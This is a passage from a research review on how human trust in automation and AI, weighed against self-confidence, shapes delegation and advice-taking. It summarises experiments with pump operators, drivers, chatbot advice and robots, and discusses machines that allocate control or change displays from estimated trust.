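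| Parameters | Five or six, shared within a condition | 152, shared by everyone | 12 for each driver |
| Data | 24 operators, 28 trials each | 340 players, ten trials each | 16 drivers, about eight minutes each |

Only Williams and colleagues' model can treat people who are high in both trust and self-confidence differently from people who are low in both, but it cannot represent small changes. If a fault grows slowly, as in See's experiment, trust in the Gao and Lee model falls a little at each step. In Williams and colleagues' model, trust is either high or low, so a gradual decline can appear only as a shift in the probabilities.

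The number of transition probabilities would grow quickly with more levels or states. With the same 18 events, three levels each of trust and self-confidence would require 648, and keeping two levels but adding workload as a third coupled state would require 432. Williams and colleagues name this growth as a limitation of their approach, and they already have little data for estimating the current model's 144.

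The driving model avoids the problem by assuming simple equations and no coupling, so a few minutes of data can be enough to fit it. But the data have to include changes of mode and changes in the ratings. In the 2026 study, Jeevanandam and Jain had to exclude three drivers who never changed mode during the part of the drive used for fitting.

Fitting a separate model to each person has a clear advantage if people differ in kind. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted trust models to people supervising a robot, in a study with 51 participants. It classed 59.2% of them as "ambivalent" in how their trust responded to the robot's performance, 32.6% as "pessimistic" and 8.2% as "optimistic". A single set of 152 probabilities averages over such differences and may describe few of the players well. The same study fitted one model to each of three clusters of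 people. Fitting by cluster could be a useful compromise for the penguin game, where ten trials are far too few to estimate 152 parameters for each player.

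## Accepting advice from AI systems

Most recent experiments with AI systems study choices like that of a student who asks a chatbot about one exam question. The student keeps control of the task and has an answer, or could work one out, so they only have to decide whether the chatbot's answer is better. An operator who switches a pump to automatic gives up control of it until they take it back, so it is not obvious that a model of pump operators should apply to choices like the student's.

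### Control for a period, advice on one item

An operator who hands over control is committed to whatever the controller does next, whereas a person who receives advice can read it before deciding. They compare their confidence in their own answer to a particular question with their belief in the AI's answer. Both can change completely from one question to the next, while an operator's confidence in running a pump rarely changes sharply from minute to minute unless there is a fault.

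There is also less reason for the threshold here, because a person can accept one answer and reject the next without the effort that changing modes takes in a plant.

If the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes and all errors are equally bad, the plain gap rule is the best rule for advice. Suppose someone is 70% sure of an answer to a yes-or-no question and believes the AI is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the AI disagrees, the chance that it is right is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. This chance is above one half exactly when belief in the AI exceeds self-confidence. The rule still requires people to hold accurate beliefs on a common scale, which the earlier experiments give little reason to expect.

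Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish delegation, where the person leaves the AI's answer unrevised, from consultation, where the person gets suggestions but makes the decision. This difference can matter more than the AI's ability. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with an AI that served as adviser, coach or delegate. They bypassed the AI in 45% to 57% of turns, and those with an adviser made its proposals more conservative. The delegate gained more, which the study attributes to people not filtering its proposals rather than to a more capable AI.

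### Confidence before seeing the AI's answer

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students RAVEN puzzles, in which eight pictures follow a pattern and the solver picks the missing ninth from eight options. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one block of puzzles and DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, in the other.

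In the 206 trials where the AI disagreed with the student's first answer, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adoption by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), after adjusting for whether the student and the AI had been right.

This is good evidence that self-confidence matters, because students rated it before they saw the advice and not after the choice, as in Patton's experiments. But the analysis was exploratory and nobody manipulated confidence, so some of the effect may arise because confident people also tend to be stubborn.

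The result does not test whether students subtract their self-confidence from their confidence in the AI. Cohen and colleagues report no rating of confidence in the AI before the choice, and they told every student that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If all students therefore had the same confidence in the AI, subtracting self-confidence from it would order the trials the same way as self-confidence alone, and so would dividing one by the other. A test of subtraction would have to vary both and check whether a rise in one cancels an equal rise in the other.

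The 76% was also the wrong figure for deciding whether to accept the AI's answer over one's own. Cohen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. An AI's overall accuracy includes the easy items on which everyone agrees, so it can be a poor guide to who is right when the person and the AI disagree.

### Asking for advice from GPT-4

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) comes closer to testing subtraction. In the study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office retreat. Before each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then request advice, which GPT-4 had written in advance and was the same for everyone.

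People requested advice for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about 5.2, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5.4. Raising both by one standard deviation would leave the odds almost unchanged, as expected if requests depend on the difference between the two. There was no sign of an interaction between them (p = 0.52), unlike in Patton's third experiment.

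Equal weights per standard deviation need not be equal weights per point, because one rating may vary more than the other. Requesting advice also took only a click, and people could ignore the advice, so the result concerns looking at advice more than accepting it. To measure acceptance, Colombatto and colleagues scored how closely the finished plan resembled the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. As expected, similarity fell with self-confidence and rose with confidence in the AI, but the effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.02 per standard deviation.

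### How advice changes the two ratings

In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 146 people to receive the advice for the second and third events and 154 to work alone. The advice raised confidence in the AI by 0.24 standard deviations for someone who began at the average.

They conclude that advice also raises self-confidence, but their regression does not support this. Advice made no difference for someone with average initial self-confidence (p = 0.999). It instead weakened the link between initial and final self-confidence. A person who began one standard deviation above or below average ended about 0.79 standard deviations from average on the same side without advice, and about 0.68 with it. Advice therefore seems to have raised self-confidence in people who started low and slightly lowered it in people who started high. When everyone planned the fourth event without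 advice, neither kind of confidence differed reliably between the groups.

Results differ when people collaborate with an AI for longer. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with GPT-4.1 beside the text editor. Before each new prompt they rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in the model and their confidence in finishing the task alone, which Park and colleagues call self-efficacy. Self-confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn on average, while trust rose by 0.111. At those rates, trust rises by about one point relative to self-confidence over a typical session of 4.67 turns.

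Self-confidence stayed roughly level for most writers (56.6%), fell by at least two points for 27.5%, and dropped but recovered for 10.9%. Trust stayed level for 76.5% and rose by at least two points for 15.6%, mostly people who had started with less trust.

The trust and self-confidence ratings were also linked, with self-confidence falling more slowly when trust was higher. At the average trust of 6, self-confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn, and the fitted model implies a fall of 0.077 at a trust of 7 and 0.191 at a trust of 4. Gao and Lee's equations don't include this link between trust and the change in self-confidence.

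Park and colleagues suggest that writers lose confidence because they compare themselves with a model that produces polished text in seconds. This is plausible, but their study had no group that wrote without the model. In the second planning study, self-confidence fell slightly over the session whether or not people received advice, so part of the writers' decline may come from working on a demanding task.

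### Beliefs that stay put

Biswas and colleagues collected the belief ratings described earlier, most of which did not change after feedback, in an experiment with a scripted AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and they rated both the AI and their own self-confidence.

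The analysis used ratings from before each choice, which avoids the timing problem in the pasteurisation studies, but it did not control for the previous choice. Belief in the AI strongly predicted delegation. Biswas and colleagues give two accounts of the role of self-confidence. In the abstract, self-confidence reduces delegation even when belief is held constant, but in the introduction it does not predict delegation once they control for belief. The first account is compatible with the gap rule, while the second would explain delegation by belief in the AI alone.

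Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy on grammar is a poor guide to its accuracy on images.

In their August 2026 reanalysis of these data, Biswas and colleagues tried to separate inertia from learning by fitting 18 models to each person's ratings on each task. In the main comparison, a "no change" model fitted best in 35.5% of 656 cases, and a model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26.1%. These labels are rough, because when the researchers simulated data from known models, their method picked the right one only 60% of the time for "no change" and 40% for separate rates.

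One of the other models applies a threshold to belief itself. The person keeps a running estimate but changes the rating only when the estimate has moved far enough from it. Suppose the rating starts at 0.70, with the weight of ten earlier observations, and the threshold is 0.10. After one wrong answer the estimate is 7/11, or 0.64, and the rating stays at 0.70. After a second the estimate is 7/12, or 0.58, and the rating drops to match it. This threshold delays the reported belief, whereas Gao and Lee's delays the choice after beliefs have changed. An observer who saw only late reactions could not tell which threshold had caused them.

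People changed their ratings about as often after giving their own answer (33% of trials) as after delegating (30%). In both cases, everyone saw the AI's answer and the correct one, so they could always see how the AI performed.

### A model with stakes

Ding, Pan and colleagues at Beihang University built a model that restores payoffs to the comparison (*A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, 2025). They had 21 people watch five balls move towards a point for three seconds and pick the one that would arrive first. Participants then saw the recommendation of a simulated AI, which was right 90%, 80% or 60% of the time in different blocks, and decided whose answer would count. They won or lost 30 points if they accepted the AI's answer, and 10 if they kept their own.

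The model first estimates how likely the person thinks each answer is to be right, given the difficulty of the item. It then subtracts the expected points from keeping one's own answer from the expected points from accepting the AI's:

Difference = 30 × (2 × confidence in AI − 1) − 10 × (2 × self-confidence − 1)

The examples below use invented confidence levels and leave out personal bias.

| Self-confidence | Confidence in AI | Expected points, own answer | Expected points, AI's answer | Better choice | Plain gap rule |
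|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 8 | 12 | AI's | Own |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | Own | Own |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 18 | AI's | No preference |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −4 | −6 | Own | AI's |

The model still subtracts self-confidence from confidence in the AI, but it gives confidence in the AI three times the weight. The stakes determine these weights in advance, so a modeller cannot adjust them afterwards to make the rule fit the data. Unlike plain subtraction, the model also distinguishes people who are confident in both answers from people who are confident in neither.

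Ding and colleagues turn the difference into a probability of accepting the AI's answer, and predict acceptance when that probability exceeds a threshold set for each person. The predictions match 97.6% of choices on average, and between 92.3% and 100% for each person. But they chose each threshold to maximise this percentage, and fitted each person's other choice parameters to the same trials. They give no baseline, such as always predicting acceptance. That baseline might have done well, because for 18 of the 21 people the fitted bias favoured the AI when the expected points were equal.

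The model's learning rule is also odd. The model represents the AI's ability as a noise level, where less noise means a better AI. As printed, the rule changes confidence in the AI after each outcome by a learning rate times (outcome − noise), where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a learning rate of 0.035 and noise of 0.1, a mistake lowers confidence by only 0.0035, while a success raises it by 0.0315. Someone who thinks highly of the AI would therefore barely react to its mistakes, which is the opposite of the usual negativity bias.

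The ratings are consistent with Gao and Lee on one point. People were less confident in the AI that was right 60% of the time than in the one that was right 90% of the time, but their self-confidence did not differ between the two AIs.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

People who get advice from an AI can see its answer but often cannot tell whether it is right. In Gao and Lee's model, their belief in the AI would drift back towards its starting point when they cannot tell.

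The planning and writing studies do not fit this. Nobody told the planners whether GPT-4's advice was good, yet those who received it became more confident in the AI. In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues had even removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who saw the advice included 17.9% of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who worked alone, so many of those who saw it apparently did not check it for omissions.

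People seem to rely on signs of quality other than correctness. Park and colleagues suggest that writers count each fluent reply as a success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed an AI's advice more when its component outputs agreed, even though agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

A modeller could keep the first-order update and replace capability with how good the answer looks. Trust would have the same inertia but respond differently to faults, because it would not fall if an AI became less accurate while staying fluent. Following bad advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered it from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task.

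### When the AI's answer changes self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, only manual performance changes self-confidence. In a randomised experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that the shift lasted after the AI was gone. For most people, the shift made self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it, according to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

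The gap between trust in an AI and self-confidence is harder to predict if the AI's stated confidence also changes self-confidence. For example, if someone is 50% sure of their own answer and believes the AI's answer is 90% likely to be right, the gap is 40 percentage points. If the AI's stated confidence of 90% pulls self-confidence 30% of the way towards it, self-confidence rises to 62% and the gap shrinks to 28 points. A confident AI could therefore make people surer of both answers without much changing which one they choose.

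Self-confidence also becomes harder to measure. In the puzzle study, explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 while accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.8%. By then some students were rating an answer they had taken from the AI, so their ratings no longer measured confidence in their own work. To test the gap rule, researchers need to collect a confidence rating before the advice appears.

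Even ratings of trust and self-confidence taken at the right time may miss something that affects reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examined an AI that withheld some of its answers. People who thought they had little expertise accepted less of the advice it did give, but the study found no change in initial self-confidence or in confidence in the AI, so the gap rule can't explain the lower acceptance.

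### When the person and the AI share the work

A writer using a language model may supply the argument, take the model's wording and then rewrite half of it, so there are no automatic and manual modes to switch between. We can learn little about this division of work from a single gap between trust and self-confidence for the whole essay, although a writer could have one gap for ideas and another for grammar.

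How people share the work with a model seems to be linked to their self-confidence. In Park and colleagues' study, writers whose self-confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose self-confidence stayed level, and their essays contained more of its wording. Writers whose self-confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose self-confidence kept falling. The link could run either way, since losing confidence may lead people to request edits, and watching the model rewrite their sentences may lower their confidence.

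Sharing a task with an AI model also removes evidence about the person's own skill. An operator who takes over a pump soon finds out how well they can run it, but a writer who keeps working with the model sees only the joint result, so they may not learn how well they write without it, even while working hard.

People with low self-confidence do not always rely on AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, people who preferred to negotiate without AI had the lowest confidence before the game, 3.63 compared with 4.00 to 4.25 for the others. Under the gap rule, they must have trusted the AI even less than they trusted themselves.

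Stronger systems could change these results. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all well behind the best models of late 2026, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 RAVEN puzzles. If an AI solved nearly all of them, a student who disagreed with it would almost always be wrong, however sure they felt. Adopting its answer only 35.9% of the time would then be a serious mistake, and a student who never learned the right answers would have little reason to adopt it more often.

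## Machines that allocate control from estimated trust and self-confidence

In the models described so far, the person decides who controls the task and the researcher tries to predict the decision. Some engineers instead program a computer to estimate the person's trust, self-confidence or workload during the task, and to change the level of automation or the display accordingly. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest, for instance, that a driver who trusts a car more than its reliability warrants may need a longer warning before taking over.

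Few systems yet allocate control from estimates of trust and self-confidence. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (2026), by Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested a mathematical model of trust in a robotics experiment. Some of these models estimate people's trust in the robot, and others estimate how far the robot should trust people. The review notes that robots seldom use models of human trust to change their behaviour, although researchers have recently begun to try.

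### Switching when performance leaves a band

The scheme closest to the gap rule comes from Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the computer calculates the gap at each time step k from performance alone:

gap(k) = a × robot performance(k) − b × human performance(k)

The first term stands for trust and the second for self-confidence, and a and b are constants. The computer changes the level of autonomy to keep the gap within a set range. The scheme accounts for decay in the robot's performance and for the effect of overload on the person's. Its treatment of overload draws on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform best under moderate pressure.

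In this example with invented numbers, both constants are 1 and the band runs from −0.2 to 0.2. While the robot works alone, its performance falls by 0.1 per step and the resting operator's potential performance rises by 0.05. Under manual control, both changes reverse.

| Step | Robot performance | Human performance | Gap | Mode the computer selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Autonomous |
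| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Autonomous |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Autonomous |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Autonomous |

After step 7 the cycle repeats, so the robot and the operator take turns and neither deteriorates for long. The result depends heavily on the constants. If b were 1.5, the gap at step 1 would be 0.70 − 0.975 = −0.275, and the operator would get control two steps earlier.

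With equal constants, the formula compares two performances, so an operator who overrates their own skill gets the same calculated gap as one who judges it correctly. This is deliberate. Wang (2017), in the slides *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning*, separates subjective trust from "objective trust", or trustworthiness, and bases the decision aids on objective measures because misplaced trust leads people to allocate control badly.

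Saeidi and Wang report experiments in which the scheme could reproduce how people allocate control. But constants that reproduce an overconfident operator's choices will also reproduce the overconfidence, which conflicts with the aim of removing bias. They therefore added an algorithm that gradually moves the operator towards a better pattern of allocation, and demonstrated it in simulations. The algorithm uses model predictive control, in which a computer simulates several steps ahead, carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again. According to Williams and colleagues, Saeidi and Wang's 2019 version switches between fully manual and fully autonomous modes.

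### Changing what the person sees

A machine can also leave the choice to the person and change the information they base it on. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, did this in an online game in which people searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen. Searching a building in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added another 20. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and its recommendation was right 70% of the time.

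The robot's reports had three levels of transparency. The lowest level gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had registered, and the highest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The computer estimated trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to respond. Its model, fitted to data from 196 people, has hidden high and low states like those in the penguin game. The computer then chose the level of transparency expected to give the best mix of good decisions and quick responses. When the two goals had equal weight, it never showed the images, because they slowed people down. When decisions had 91% or 95% of the weight, it showed the images to people who very probably trusted the robot, so that they would check its advice.

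Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested these policies. People made the best decisions when the robot always showed the images, but they responded faster at the two lower levels of transparency. The adaptive policies fell between permanently high and permanently low transparency in both decision quality and speed. The policy with 91% of the weight on decisions led to better but slower decisions than permanently medium transparency.

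Adaptation was therefore a compromise between the two goals, and it did not beat the best fixed display at either. A robot that showed the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also have produced intermediate results. Neither experiment tested such a policy, so the results do not establish that estimating trust helped.

The game also shows why well-calibrated trust is not enough for a good decision. Gunmen were in half the buildings, so after a recommendation of light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Light armour would take 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's exact accuracy, and had nothing else to go on, should therefore have worn heavy armour every time.

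### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which had obstacles in front of them. The robot could try to collect an object itself or ask the supervisor to steer its arm, and the supervisor could interrupt any attempt. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it asked for help, 0 when the supervisor interrupted and −4 when the robot failed.

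In a model fitted to 33 people, supervisors let a robot attempt a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. Trust hardly affected what they did with easy objects. Under a policy derived from this model, the robot asks for help only when the object is hard and the probability of high trust is 73% or less.

They compared it with a policy that ignored trust and chose the action with the higher expected score. Supervisors had interrupted 18.5% of attempts at hard objects, so an attempt was worth 0.815 × (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) = 1.02 points, just above the 1 point for asking for help. This policy therefore never asked, but it would have asked with every hard object if the interruption rate had been above 20%.

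Eighteen new people worked with both policies, for 40 objects each. The median score was 84 with the policy that used trust and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also rated their trust in the robot higher after working with the policy that used trust (50.7 compared with 44.9).

This is a clear improvement, but it is larger than expected from the researchers' figures. By those figures, a robot that never asked for help would average about 76 points, and only about 81 even if nobody ever interrupted it. That leaves less than five points to gain, assuming that supervisors could not tell which attempts would fail. The observed difference was 15 points, so luck with the robot's failures may have contributed, or asking for help may have benefits that the model misses.

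### Preference against expected value

The policy that ignored trust allocates control by expected value, an approach that Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman applied in 2000 to the choice between people and automation. For each controller, the designer multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, then gives control to the one with the higher total. Unlike the gap rule, which uses what the person believes and feels, this calculation uses actual capabilities and the consequences of errors.

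The two disagree most plainly when an overconfident person is the worse controller. Suppose the automation succeeds at 80% of jobs and the person at 65%, but the person puts these figures at 75% and 85%. If trust and self-confidence match those beliefs and all failures are equally costly, the results are:

| How the machine allocates control | Trust | Self-confidence | Controller | Successes in 100 jobs |
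|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the person's gap | 0.75 | 0.85 | Person | 65 |
| By expected value | 0.75 | 0.85 | Automation | 80 |
| By the gap, after correcting both beliefs | 0.80 | 0.65 | Automation | 80 |

Allocating control by the gap between trust and self-confidence gives the person the mode they prefer, but yields 15 fewer successes than allocating by expected value would if the person went along with it. They may not. If this person took over 57% of the time, as the distrustful supervisors did with hard objects, the total would be only about 71 successes. An engineer who wants to maximise performance therefore still has reason to estimate trust, because it helps predict whether people will let the machine finish.

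Unequal penalties for failure can reverse the allocation. Suppose automation succeeds with probability 0.8 and the person with probability 0.65. If each success earns 1 point, and a failure loses 3 points under automation but 1 under manual control, automation averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points per job and the person averages 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so the person should keep control.

Correcting the beliefs is the most attractive option in the table, since the person then prefers the mode that performs better. But the corrected gap of 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.27 that Gao and Lee used, so a person already working by hand might not switch. The machine would have to suggest switching as well as supply the facts.

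Some evidence suggests that beliefs can be corrected in advance. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022), people could switch freely between steering a robot across a grid and letting it drive itself. When they first received the robot's own prediction of how well it would do, their use of it matched its actual proficiency more closely and performance improved. Their trust ratings rose only slightly.

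Warnings during the task look less promising. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that compares a human-side trust value with a machine-side one and issues prompts when they diverge. A fixed warning left the human-side value unchanged on 21 of 26 steps where trust was too high. Corrective prompts narrowed the difference on all six such steps where they appeared, but only by raising the machine-side value, so this result is not evidence that anyone became more cautious.

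Most other recent work has not tested whether adaptation improves performance. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet connected their estimates of drivers' trust, risk and workload to a car that responds to them. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* likewise leaves adjusting the robot to future work. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) did test an adaptive machine with people, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals and merged with an autonomous one 20 times under each of three controllers. But the study asked them about trust, comfort and whether they could anticipate the autonomous car, so it was designed more to assess how people experience adaptation than how well they perform with it.

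### Mistaking behaviour for trust

A machine that estimates trust only from reliance can misclassify good judgement as distrust. In the model that Akash and colleagues fitted, people with high trust followed the recommendation 97.9% of the time and people with low trust rejected it 99.7% of the time, so the hidden trust state is almost equivalent to the person's last choice. Someone who studied the thermal images, followed the robot's good advice and rejected the bad would appear to alternate between high and low trust, even if their opinion of the robot had not changed.

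Stated trust often predicts reliance poorly, but researchers commonly treat the two as interchangeable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies have used how often people follow an AI's predictions to measure both the calibration of trust and the appropriateness of reliance. A study that uses the same measure for both cannot test whether calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance.

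Estimating trust from performance has the opposite weakness, because it misses anything that changes a person's opinion without changing the results. At Tsukuba, a faulty display lowered trust in a pump that was working properly. A computer estimating trust only from the pump's output would have missed the drop, and could have kept the automation on while the operator was getting ready to take over.

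Mangalindan and colleagues also used only behaviour in their model, but they checked it against trust ratings from 0 to 10. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings, which supports calling the hidden state trust. However, nobody gave a rating below 3, so the check provides little evidence about people who strongly distrust the robot, the group it is most important for a machine to identify.

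Acting on the estimate can also prevent a machine from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In the shelf task, supervisors always helped when the robot asked, whatever their trust, so their response to a request revealed nothing about their trust. If Mangalindan and colleagues' robot became certain that trust was low, it would stop attempting hard objects, and successes with easy ones would not change its estimate. The estimate could then recover only because, in the model, each request with a hard object has a 13% chance of restoring trust. At that rate the robot would need ten requests to pass the 73% mark, which is half the hard objects in a session. The 13% is very uncertain, with a standard error of 17 points. The robot could get evidence of the supervisor's trust sooner by attempting a hard object now and then, or by asking the supervisor for a rating.
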